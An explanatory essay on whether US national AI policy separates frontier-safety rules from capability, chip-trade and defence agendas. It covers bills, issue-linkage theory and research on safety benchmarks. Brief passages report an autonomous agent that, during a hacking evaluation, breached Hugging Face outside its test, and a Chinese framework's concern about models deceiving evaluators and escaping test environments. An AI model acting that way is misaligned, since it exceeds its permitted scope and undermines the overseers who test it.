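# Separating AI safety from capability, trade and military agendas in national AI policy

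## The four agendas and what it means to separate them

National AI policy is the set of laws, budgets, licences and agreements through which a government deals with artificial intelligence. A government with an AI industry usually has four aims: to make AI safe, to strengthen its own country's AI, to sell AI and AI chips abroad, and to use AI in defence. It can pursue all four through the same ministries and bills, or it can handle safety separately, through a body, law, committee or negotiation that deals with AI hazards and has no duty to promote AI, trade or defence.

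In late November 2026 the United States Congress was separating some AI agendas and combining others. Members of the House of Representatives were redrafting bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that one of them, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go on without her Republican co-author. Limits on chip sales to China were moving through the annual defence bill instead, and the Senate's version already contained three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senators also disagreed over which committees should handle AI. In a letter to his party's two candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat,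 proposed a Select Committee on AI to work beside the existing committees. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

Safety had its own bills, chip exports were treated as part of defence, and nobody had settled which Senate committee was responsible for AI. This arrangement resulted from many small choices by sponsors and chairmen about where to put a bill. Those choices are easier to compare once the four aims are defined.

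### The four agendas

| Agenda | Aim | Usual instruments | Usual ministry | US example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Prevent serious harm from AI systems | Testing, audits, incident reports, power to stop a system | No settled home; US bills name commerce, homeland security and intelligence bodies | The FRONTIER Act |
| Capability | Make the country's AI more powerful or more widely used | Research money, training, lighter regulation | Science, industry or economy | The White House legislative framework of March 2026 |
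| Trade | Sell AI and chips abroad on terms the government accepts | Export licences, tariffs, trade agreements | Trade or commerce | Licences to sell Nvidia chips to Chinese firms |
| Defence | Use AI in military and intelligence work, and keep it from adversaries | Procurement, defence budgets, lists of hostile companies | Defence | The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors describe it as a risk-based national framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would require companies that train frontier models to publicly disclose information about each model, write a plan for severe risks, report safety incidents, and undergo checks by outside verification organisations.

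The White House framework has a different emphasis. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the framework's seven priorities, which include "Enabling Innovation and Ensuring American AI Dominance" and displacing "cumbersome" state AI laws. No heading covers the dangers of frontier models, though child protection and free speech each have one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, calling the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

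A government's trade and defence agendas can conflict over the same customer. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list.

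The table sorts aims, but a single measure can serve several of them. Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. They are a trade instrument, but their sponsors usually defend them on military grounds. Testing can also serve several aims. A draft bill of June 2026 would write the federal testing centre into law, and the centre would assess AI systems from the United States and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An evaluation of a Chinese model may reveal a hazard, and US officials also learn from it how far behind China is. Policy analysts call a measure dual use when it serves both a protective or civilian purpose and a competitive or military one.

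### Which hazards count as safety

"AI safety" has wide and narrow senses. The narrow sense, used here, covers three kinds of hazard. Misuse for serious harm is using an AI system to do something such as build a weapon or attack a computer network. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A major accident is an unintended failure that kills or injures many people or does very large damage.

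The June draft, the Great American AI Act by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the harm must result from help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight. This definition covers misuse and loss of control well, but accidents only in part. If a model misled engineers who stayed in charge throughout, and a plant exploded, the definition would probably not cover the case.

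Real incidents can also fall into more than one category. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. This looks like both an accident and a loss of control, because OpenAI had asked for hacking within a test and the agent hacked a platform outside it.

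Much of what voters mean by AI policy falls outside these four agendas. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights, along with frontier-model safety, as likely subjects for the next Congress. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Politicians tend to mix these issues together. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* describes a video in which Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland discussed bioweapons and cyberattacks, then electricity bills and privacy, and then a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train other AI systems beyond human capacity to intervene.

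The label a politician chooses can also determine which agency gets the work. Hickenlooper classes cyber and biological risk as "national security challenges", and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, reasons the same way. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that his American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, examine powerful models before release. The bill would therefore have a defence agency assess hazards that belong to the safety agenda.

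### Linkage and delinking

Linkage means making a decision on one issue depend on a decision on another. Delinking means deciding an issue on its own, so that disputes over other issues do not delay it.

Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, is a clear example of linkage. It tied together two largely unrelated policies by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal money for broadband networks. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Executive orders also have limits. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues in Broadband Breakfast that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and an order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security set up only a voluntary scheme under which developers may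 give the government early access to their models.

Congress links issues mostly by putting them in the same bill. An ordinary bill has to get through committee and a vote in each chamber before it reaches the president, who can veto it, and most AI bills have stalled along the way. Saxena found that eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Members therefore add provisions on other subjects, called riders, to must-pass bills, which legislators feel bound to enact. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Once the chip bills are attached to the NDAA, a legislator who wants to stop them has to vote against the military's annual bill,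 and a president has to veto it.

The opposite demand is for a "clean" bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) asks for the defence bill without the chip provisions because they would harm the American chip industry. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wants the provisions delinked from the bill because he opposes them. People who call for an issue to be treated "on its own merits" may want it to succeed alone or expect it to fail alone, and the wording does not show which.

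Many American bargains over AI depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal rule that sets a floor leaves stricter state rules in force, while one that sets a ceiling overrides them. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have required safety plans and audits for the largest developers, duties that would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lawmakers had still not agreed on this point in December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

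### Five places where separation can occur

Separation is a standing arrangement, whereas delinking concerns a particular decision. A government can build separation into an agency, a statute, a committee, the scope of a law or an international negotiation.

Separating the agendas within an agency depends on which office does the safety work and what else that office has to do. The June draft relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office that would evaluate AI systems and develop voluntary standards. The draft would give it $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI doesn't grant export licences, but its parent, the Commerce Department, does, so separate offices handle safety and trade under the same secretary.

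Separation by statute means that safety rules have their own law. The June draft ran to 269 pages and covered research funding, teacher training and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft as a separate safety bill. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws. Separate laws are not necessarily strict, however. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while those that passed were modest and close to what industry already did.

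A legislature can also separate safety through committee jurisdiction, which sets the subjects each committee handles. The House currently spreads safety bills across committees, and three bills about the same class of model went to four of them. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to keep an off switch on powerful systems, went to Homeland Security, and Gottheimer's bill went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence.

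A law can separate agendas through a scope exemption, a clause that excludes certain things from what the law covers. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The effects of such exemptions can be hard to foresee. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberate attack by testers). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but that breach involved an unreleased model and began in a test, so the bill as worded might well not have covered it.

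Finally, governments can separate safety in their dealings with one another by addressing AI hazards in a meeting or agreement that does not cover tariffs, chips or weapons. The June draft leans toward combining the agendas. It would have the Energy Department and the federal standards institute build coalitions of friendly governments that expressly exclude China, and the tasks FedScoop lists for them range from sharing cybersecurity practices to promoting American-made standards abroad.

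These choices are largely independent of each other, so a country can separate safety from the other agendas in one place and join them in another. Any claim that a country "separates safety" therefore has to specify where. Gottheimer's bill is a standalone safety statute, but it joins safety to defence at the agency level. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems from its scope, but its first article lists the uptake of AI and support for innovation among its purposes, alongside the protection of health and safety. The separation can also change over time within one text. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft so that each committee would get its own part, and Obernolte then said the parts could be recombined into a single bill for a vote in December.

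### Independence and coordination

Independence is freedom from political direction, and a separate body may have very little of it. DLA Piper notes that under the June draft, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint CAISI's director. The office would have its own name, budget and legal basis, but it would still answer to a cabinet member whose job includes promoting exports. In 2025, for example, Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, as it was called under Biden, and no act of Congress prevented him. A body can also be independent without being separate. For example, a commission whose members no president can easily dismiss may have a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an activity and to regulate it.

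The word "independent" is also confusing because American bills use it for auditors or verification organisations that are independent of the AI developer. That protects an audit from the company under review, but not from pressure by a minister.

A separate body does not necessarily have power, either. The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of four bills described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could establish causes and recommend changes, but it could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability based on its findings.

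Coordination means that separate bodies consult each other while each keeps its own decisions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, but the decision would remain its own. An arrangement goes beyond coordination when the other body's view is binding. Under Gottheimer's bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, but a developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This would give a defence agency a conditional veto over a civilian product. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

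## When joining issues helps a safety rule and when it blocks one

Gottheimer's bill would join safety to defence within an agency. Politicians can also join issues by bargaining, when one side accepts a safety rule only if it gets something on trade, chips or state law. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains since the 1970s, mostly in talks between governments. They found that joining issues can help pass a proposal that would fail alone, but can also block one that would otherwise pass. The outcome depends largely on how much each party gains or loses on each issue.

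### The theory of issue linkage

Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that the best-known linkages of the 1970s looked like attempts by countries to use bargaining strength from one field in another. Richard Nixon, for example, got Japan to accept a textile deal it disliked by tying the deal to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Tollison and Willett argued that linkage could also benefit both sides when two governments care most about different issues, just as two people with different tastes can each gain from a swap. Linkage would then allow agreements that neither government would sign on one issue alone.

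Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can let a powerful party gain at the other's expense. It can also create, widen, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Sebenius warned that complexity, transaction costs and the need for more information may alter these effects. Adding chip exports to a safety negotiation, for instance, will probably bring in another ministry and its lawyers.

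*Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) argues that governments come to see issues as connected because people redefine them as their knowledge and goals change, with examples from money, the oceans and technology transfer. It distinguishes tactical linkage, in which negotiators join unrelated subjects for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which they believe that one subject affects the other. Trump's order tying broadband money to state AI laws was tactical. The link between chip exports and frontier safety is harder to classify. Officials will see a chip limit as a safety measure if they mainly fear that a Chinese laboratory will train a hazardous model, but not if they mainly fear accidents at American companies.

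### Three worked cases

Suppose two parties, A and B, must both agree before anything passes. Each number is a party's gain or loss compared with no agreement, and each party accepts any deal that leaves it above zero.

| Case | Safety rule | Trade measure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | A +4, B −1 | A −1, B +4 | A +3, B +3 |
| Blocked rule | A +2, B +2 | A +3, B −4 | A +5, B −2 |

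In the exchange, B would reject the safety rule alone and A would reject the trade measure alone. The package passes because it gives each of them +3. Such a package works when each party gains more on one issue than it loses on the other. A could also pay B to accept the safety rule alone. If A paid 2, A would keep +2 and B would have +1. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes transfers and issue linkage as probably the most popular proposals for getting countries to cooperate. Legislators cannot lawfully pay each other for votes, so they have to trade provisions instead.

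The blocked rule would pass alone, because both parties gain 2 from it. If A insists on adding the trade measure, B would lose 4 on trade and 2 overall, so it refuses and the safety rule fails too. This happens whenever a party with a veto would lose more from the added issue than it gains from safety. A still has a motive to try, since the package would give it 5 instead of 2. If B's loss on trade were only 1, B would gain 1 from the package and might well accept, and A would have used the safety rule to extract a trade concession. With a loss of 4, no side payment can make both parties prefer the package, because it is worth only 3 to them together, while the safety rule alone is worth 4.

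When votes are uncertain, tying a safety rule to a trade measure can lower the rule's chance of taking effect. Suppose the safety rule would pass with probability 0.8 and the trade measure with probability 0.5, independently. If neither can take effect without the other, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, half the safety rule's chance alone. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call this kind of requirement a tie-in and model it for countries that could otherwise make separate agreements with different partners.

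The tie-in lowers the safety rule's chances even if the two votes are not independent. If the same events drove both votes, the chance that both measures pass could rise to 0.5, the lower of the two figures, but no higher. If the votes tended to go opposite ways, it could fall to 0.3. Adding more requirements lowers the chance quickly. Four independent provisions with a 0.8 chance each have only a 0.41 chance of all passing. In general, a tie-in lowers a rule's chances unless joining the issues changes how people vote. It does in the exchange, where B supports the safety rule only because of the trade measure.

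### Factions, agenda power and threats

These calculations assume that A and B are each internally united, meet once and choose freely between fixed proposals. Real negotiations differ in all these respects.

Governments and parties contain factions. B's gain of 4 on trade might combine +6 for its manufacturers and −2 for its farmers. The package still benefits B as a whole, but it fails if the farmers' allies control a committee that has to approve it. Linkage can also help a safety rule by giving manufacturers a reason to lobby for it when they would otherwise have ignored it.

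Whoever writes the package can also change its contents. In the earlier exchange, suppose that weakening the safety rule reduces A's gain and B's loss in proportion. At a quarter of its original strength, the rule is worth +1 to A and −0.25 to B. Together with the trade measure, that gives A exactly zero and B +3.75. If B drafts the package and A can only accept or refuse, B can cut the rule to just over a quarter of its strength and A will still accept. Passing such a package may therefore achieve little for advocates of safety rules.

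A party that defies a threat ends up worse off, whereas one that declines an exchange stays where it was. B would refuse the blocked package because it has a value of −2 to B, but would accept it if A could credibly threaten a penalty of 3. B would then have good reason to undo the deal later or retaliate on another issue.

*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) describes such a dispute between the United States and the European Union. In 1999 the United States imposed 100% duties on $300 million of European exports because of the EU's rules on bananas and hormone-treated beef. Congress passed a law in May 2000 to rotate the list of targeted goods, and European officials threatened a legal complaint of their own. The EU had changed neither policy by the time Davis wrote.

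### Evidence from farm trade

Davis mainly examines whether linkage opened farm markets that Japan and the EU had long protected. Her article *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) concludes that formally linking agricultural and industrial issues encouraged liberalisation in both places. The 2001 working paper, an earlier version, contains a full set of figures.

She collected American demands for access to farm markets from 1970 to 1999 and analysed 153 cases with Japan and 114 with the EU. A case was usually a negotiation over a single product, such as beef or walnuts, and she classed its result as no, minor or major liberalisation. She scored linkage from 0, for talks on farming alone, to 3, for talks in which farm and industrial issues had to be settled as one package. The Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiation of 1986 to 1994, scored 3. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s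 scored 2, because governments could choose which of its ten agreements to accept. She used ordered probit, a regression method for results that fall into ranked categories, to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held at their averages.

| Factor | Japan: change in the chance of major liberalisation | EU: change in the chance of major liberalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest linkage instead of none | +70 points (45 to 86) | +41 points (16 to 62) |
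| Ruling that the policy broke trade law | +66 points (49 to 78) | No significant effect |
| Settlement in legal consultations, before any ruling | No significant effect | +24 points (0 to 47) |
| Strong American threat | +38 points (9 to 62) | No significant effect |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Linkage had the largest estimated effect in both places and was the only one of these factors that clearly worked in both.

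Davis argues that linkage worked by bringing exporters into the debate. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the world trade body, put every part of the Uruguay Round into a single draft. Japan's export association endorsed the draft at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan eventually accepted rice imports, which it had banned. In 1998 the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC also discussed several sectors together, but it let each government choose its own pace. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and Japan conceded nothing on fish. Exporters seem to have lobbied only when they believed they would lose their own deal if the farm talks failed, so putting several subjects on one agenda was not enough.

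She also found that when France, a strong opponent of farm reform, had the agenda power of the EU Council presidency in both the first and last years of a negotiation, the predicted chance of deadlock rose by 52 percentage points. American threats worked in Japan mainly when the governing Liberal Democratic Party was secure. When the US made a specific threat, the predicted chance of major liberalisation was 15% if the party held 40% of lower-house seats and 74% if it held 60%.

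The size of the linkage effect is somewhat uncertain because most of the cases with the top linkage score came from one negotiation, the Uruguay Round, which supplied about 47 of the 270 cases in the full dataset. These cases shared negotiators, deadlines and economic conditions, so they are weaker evidence than 47 separate negotiations would be. Linkage was also not always the better route. Japan agreed to end its beef quota in 1988 during a legal dispute, while the Uruguay Round only lowered its beef tariff. Legal rulings in Japan had nearly as large an effect as linkage, and such disputes usually involved no linkage. A safety rule might likewise gain support from an authoritative outside finding, without a bargain over other issues.

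Another difficulty is that Davis measured success on farming, the issue that needed help, while the industrial issues had less to gain from the link. Schoppa points out in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's later book, that governments in the Tokyo Round treated agriculture as a side issue and made great progress on manufacturing tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, the industrial agreements had to wait for the farm talks, which caused a ministerial meeting in Brussels to fail in December 1990. A safety rule with little support resembles agriculture, so its advocates can learn from the linkage in the Uruguay Round, but a rule with broad support resembles the manufacturing tariffs, which did well without the farm issue.

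### Evidence from alliances

Signed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage makes agreement more likely, because they leave out the negotiations that failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore collected data on failed alliance negotiations and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. Using matching, a method that compares cases with similar measured features, he found that offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the probability of agreement in European alliance talks between 1860 and 1945. He estimated the increase at 36 percentage points in his Michigan dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

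In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast also tested whether linked agreements last by looking at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. These states are a hard test because invasion is so likely that allies are often reluctant to stand by them. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other allied buffer states. Third parties attacked them less often, and their own allies broke the terms less often.

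Matching can only account for what the researcher has measured. A government that offers trade may simply want the alliance more, which could explain part of the result. Poast's later book also emphasises other causes. According to a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he argues that alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on whom to fight and how, and tend to fail when their war plans clash, especially if a party has attractive alternatives. If this carries over to AI, a trade concession could help two governments that already agree on which hazards matter, but it would probably do less for governments that disagree about the hazards.

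### From treaties to legislatures

Both studies concern governments that could each refuse to sign. They therefore apply more directly to arms control, or to AI talks between the American and Chinese leaders, than to a vote in a legislature such as Congress, where a majority can outvote the losers.

Majority voting makes some packages easier to pass, including bad ones. Suppose three legislators vote by majority. A safety rule is worth +3 to A, −1 to B and −3 to C, and a trade measure is worth −1 to A, +3 to B and −3 to C. Each proposal fails alone by two votes to one. Joined, they are worth +2 each to A and B and −6 to C, so the package passes by two votes to one despite a combined loss of 2. If the three were countries negotiating a treaty, C would refuse to sign. A legislature's approval of a package is therefore weaker evidence that it serves everyone than the parties' signatures on a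 treaty are.

The United States Congress falls between these two models. A bill can die at several stages, and in the Senate most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. A group that can stop a bill at any of these points has something close to a treaty partner's veto, so joining a safety rule to other issues can block the rule. Must-pass bills such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) are the exception.

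Compliance also works differently in domestic law than in treaties. A government can sign a treaty and later ignore it, which is why Poast's work on buffer states matters for international agreements. Congress can enact both halves of a bargain in a single vote, and the courts can enforce both. But a later Congress can repeal one half or withhold its funding. The shared three-year expiry in the Great American AI Act draft partly addressed this risk.

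Davis's account of lobbying probably carries over best, because it is already about groups within one country. Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, writes that the United States has long used linkage to increase domestic support for freer trade. But the farm talks had organised exporters who stood to gain from a wider deal, while the people a frontier safety rule protects are spread across the population and mostly have no lobby. In the June draft, the closest equivalent to the exporters was the AI companies that wanted relief from state laws. Their support would depend on how much relief they got and how weak the federal duties were, so they had a reason to bargain for weaker safety duties.

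### When to seek linkage and when to refuse it

An advocate of a safety rule should start by counting the votes it would get on its own. If the rule can pass alone, linking it to another issue offers little and exposes it to disputes over that issue. If it can't, the advocate should look for a party that has the missing votes and wants a measure it cannot get separately. The advocate should then link the two, provided that the other measure does not itself make AI more dangerous. Both measures should be in the same text, face the same vote and expire on the same date. Supporters of the other measure also need to believe that it will fail without the safety rule, or they will have no reason to lobby for the rule.

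When a package would weaken a safety rule, advocates can roughly compare it with passing the rule alone by multiplying each option's chance of passage by the share of the rule's strength that would survive. A rule with a 0.1 chance of passing alone at full strength scores 0.1. A package with a 0.5 chance that keeps 60% of the rule scores 0.3, so it is the better choice if its other provisions do no harm. If the rule had a 0.8 chance alone, the same package would be a serious mistake. Advocates also have to subtract any harm the other provisions cause. For example, if a federal safety rule is traded for a ceiling on state laws, the calculation has to include the stricter state rules that would disappear.

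Advocates should refuse linkage when a party whose consent they need would lose more on the added issue than it gains from safety, or when the added issue is likely to take years to settle. They should also ask who is proposing the package, because an opponent of a popular safety rule may find it awkward to vote against it and can instead propose joining it to a measure he knows another party will reject. They should be similarly cautious about threats, which worked in Japan only under a secure government, had no clear effect on the EU, and can lead to retaliation on issues unrelated to safety.

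Waiting is sometimes better than either choice. If Haas is right that new knowledge changes how governments define issues, a rule that lacks votes this year may have them after a major incident or a convincing test result. An advocate who expects this should be slower to accept a weak package now, especially one that would block stronger rules for years. But waiting leaves the hazard in place, and the votes may come only after the accident the rule was meant to prevent.

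## Which safety rules can be separated from capability, trade and defence

Advocates should check whether a safety rule can be separated from capability, trade and defence before trying to pass it on its own. A duty to report AI accidents has little effect on which country leads in AI, but a limit on how fast companies may automate AI research would affect that directly, whatever its purpose. The general arguments for and against a separate safety track each apply better to some rules than to others.

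### The case for a safety track

The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI hazards threaten the holders of every agenda.
2. Governments can write rules against those hazards without deciding who leads in AI, what companies may sell or how armies fight.
3. Specialists apply such rules better when officials with other aims cannot overrule them.
4. This insulation lasts when the stakes rise.

Loss of control is the simplest case of a shared hazard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). American and Chinese officials have begun to name the same dangers. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the latest framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists the risks of models deceiving their evaluators,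 breaking out of test environments and improving themselves. He added that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had cited uncontrollable agents and cyber threats as subjects for talks with Beijing.

A hazard can threaten everyone and still worry some governments much more than others. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they firmly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. The paper adds that a state's incentive to join a limit on AI may depend heavily on the gap between the leading country and the next. A government may accept the risk of losing control of AI if it thinks that outcome is unlikely and a rival's victory is likely. Supporters of a safety track can reply that governments need only a little shared fear to agree on rules that demand little of them. For example, a government that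 puts the chance of disaster at 1% may refuse to stop its laboratories but still agree to warn others when an AI system escapes.

In the early 1960s the United States shared a nuclear safety measure with the Soviet Union without affecting which side would have more weapons. It provided the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that both sides clearly gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising weapons secrets.

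Critics answer that a neutrally worded rule can still have unequal effects. If every model above a certain level of capability needs a test, the company that reaches that level first is also the first to wait for the result. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policy debates since 2022 have treated AI as a zero-sum contest in which declining to regulate counts as patriotic. On this view, any setback for an American laboratory is a gain for China. Similarly, AP reports that Donald Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he views as critical to global competition. The best reply is that nearly every law has some effect on competition, and most of these effects are too small to change anyone's position. The size of the effect has to be judged separately for each safety rule.

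Most of the evidence on insulating safety regulators comes from older ones, such as those for nuclear power and aviation, because AI safety offices are only a few years old. One worry is that AI specialists don't know enough to justify that independence, since researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's safety. A body that politicians cannot overrule is also hard to correct when it is wrong, and it may depend on the companies it oversees for staff and for access to their models. Supporters can answer that insulation is more valuable when the evidence is uncertain, because an official with a duty to promote the industry will tend to resolve doubts in its favour. This is a good reason to separate promotion from testing, but it doesn't justify exempting the testers from review by courts or legislators.

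The premise that insulation lasts has the least support. Bucknall and colleagues note that safeguards which seem sufficient while a technology looks harmless may no longer be sufficient once its security risks become evident. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a small, recent test of this premise. In its account, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026 over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, an accusation that Beijing called groundless. MacCarthy expected Washington to tighten its chip controls but not to see the scandal end the planned safety talks.

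If he was right, the talks were partly insulated from the chip dispute. But this was a forecast, and talks are easy to continue because they require little commitment. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If so, they might not survive the loss of that lead. A government can make a safety track harder to abandon by basing it on a statute or treaty, though neither would guarantee that it survives a crisis.

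### The case against separation

The rival argument has three premises:

1. Safety measures and competitive measures often use the same instrument.
2. The trade-offs between them are political and belong to accountable leaders.
3. Other officials ignore a safety track that has no leverage.

Chip policy is the clearest example of a tool that can serve both safety and national rivalry. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could restrain advanced AI by limiting the computing power used to train models and by restricting some research. To keep that option open, it recommends that governments track AI hardware, keep the chip supply chain concentrated and invest in monitoring. A government that only wanted to hold back a rival might take much the same steps.

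Techniques for controlling models can also serve other purposes. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could misuse alignment methods, which developers use to make models behave as intended, but it opposes stopping alignment research. Supporters of separation can reply that two bodies can use the same tool and still make separate decisions. For example, a commerce ministry could share its records of chip sales with a safety agency and let the agency decide what they imply about hazards. But the ministry could also withhold the records, or stop collecting them when its priorities changed.

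The claim about accountability starts from the premise that no test can determine how much risk a country should accept in return for faster growth or a military advantage. Even calling a model "safe" involves a value judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. One answer is for legislators to decide how much harm is too much, as the Great American AI Act draft did in defining catastrophic risk, and for specialists to judge whether a model is likely to cause it. That works less well when the evidence is poor, because specialists then have to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed danger, which is again a political choice.

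Leverage matters most when someone stands to lose a lot from a rule. China's framework calls for developers to validate safety during training, but Zhao describes it as guidance that gives outside evaluators no enforceable access. The accord that American AI executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. These examples don't prove that a separate safety track must be weak, since a legislature could give a safety agency its own power to stop a release. But those who stand to lose from a rule will want something in return, and a body that deals only with hazards has little to offer them.

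The argument that some safety rules can stand alone is partly compatible with the argument that safety and competition often use the same policy instruments. They differ on how large the overlap is, and much of the research on that question concerns AI models themselves.

### How far safety and capability overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure general ability. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule. They collected models' results on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the single score that best explained the differences between models. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their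 ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of +100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | +82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +81.2% |
| It gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | +78.7% |
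| It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | +33.2% |
| It resists jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| It does not repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

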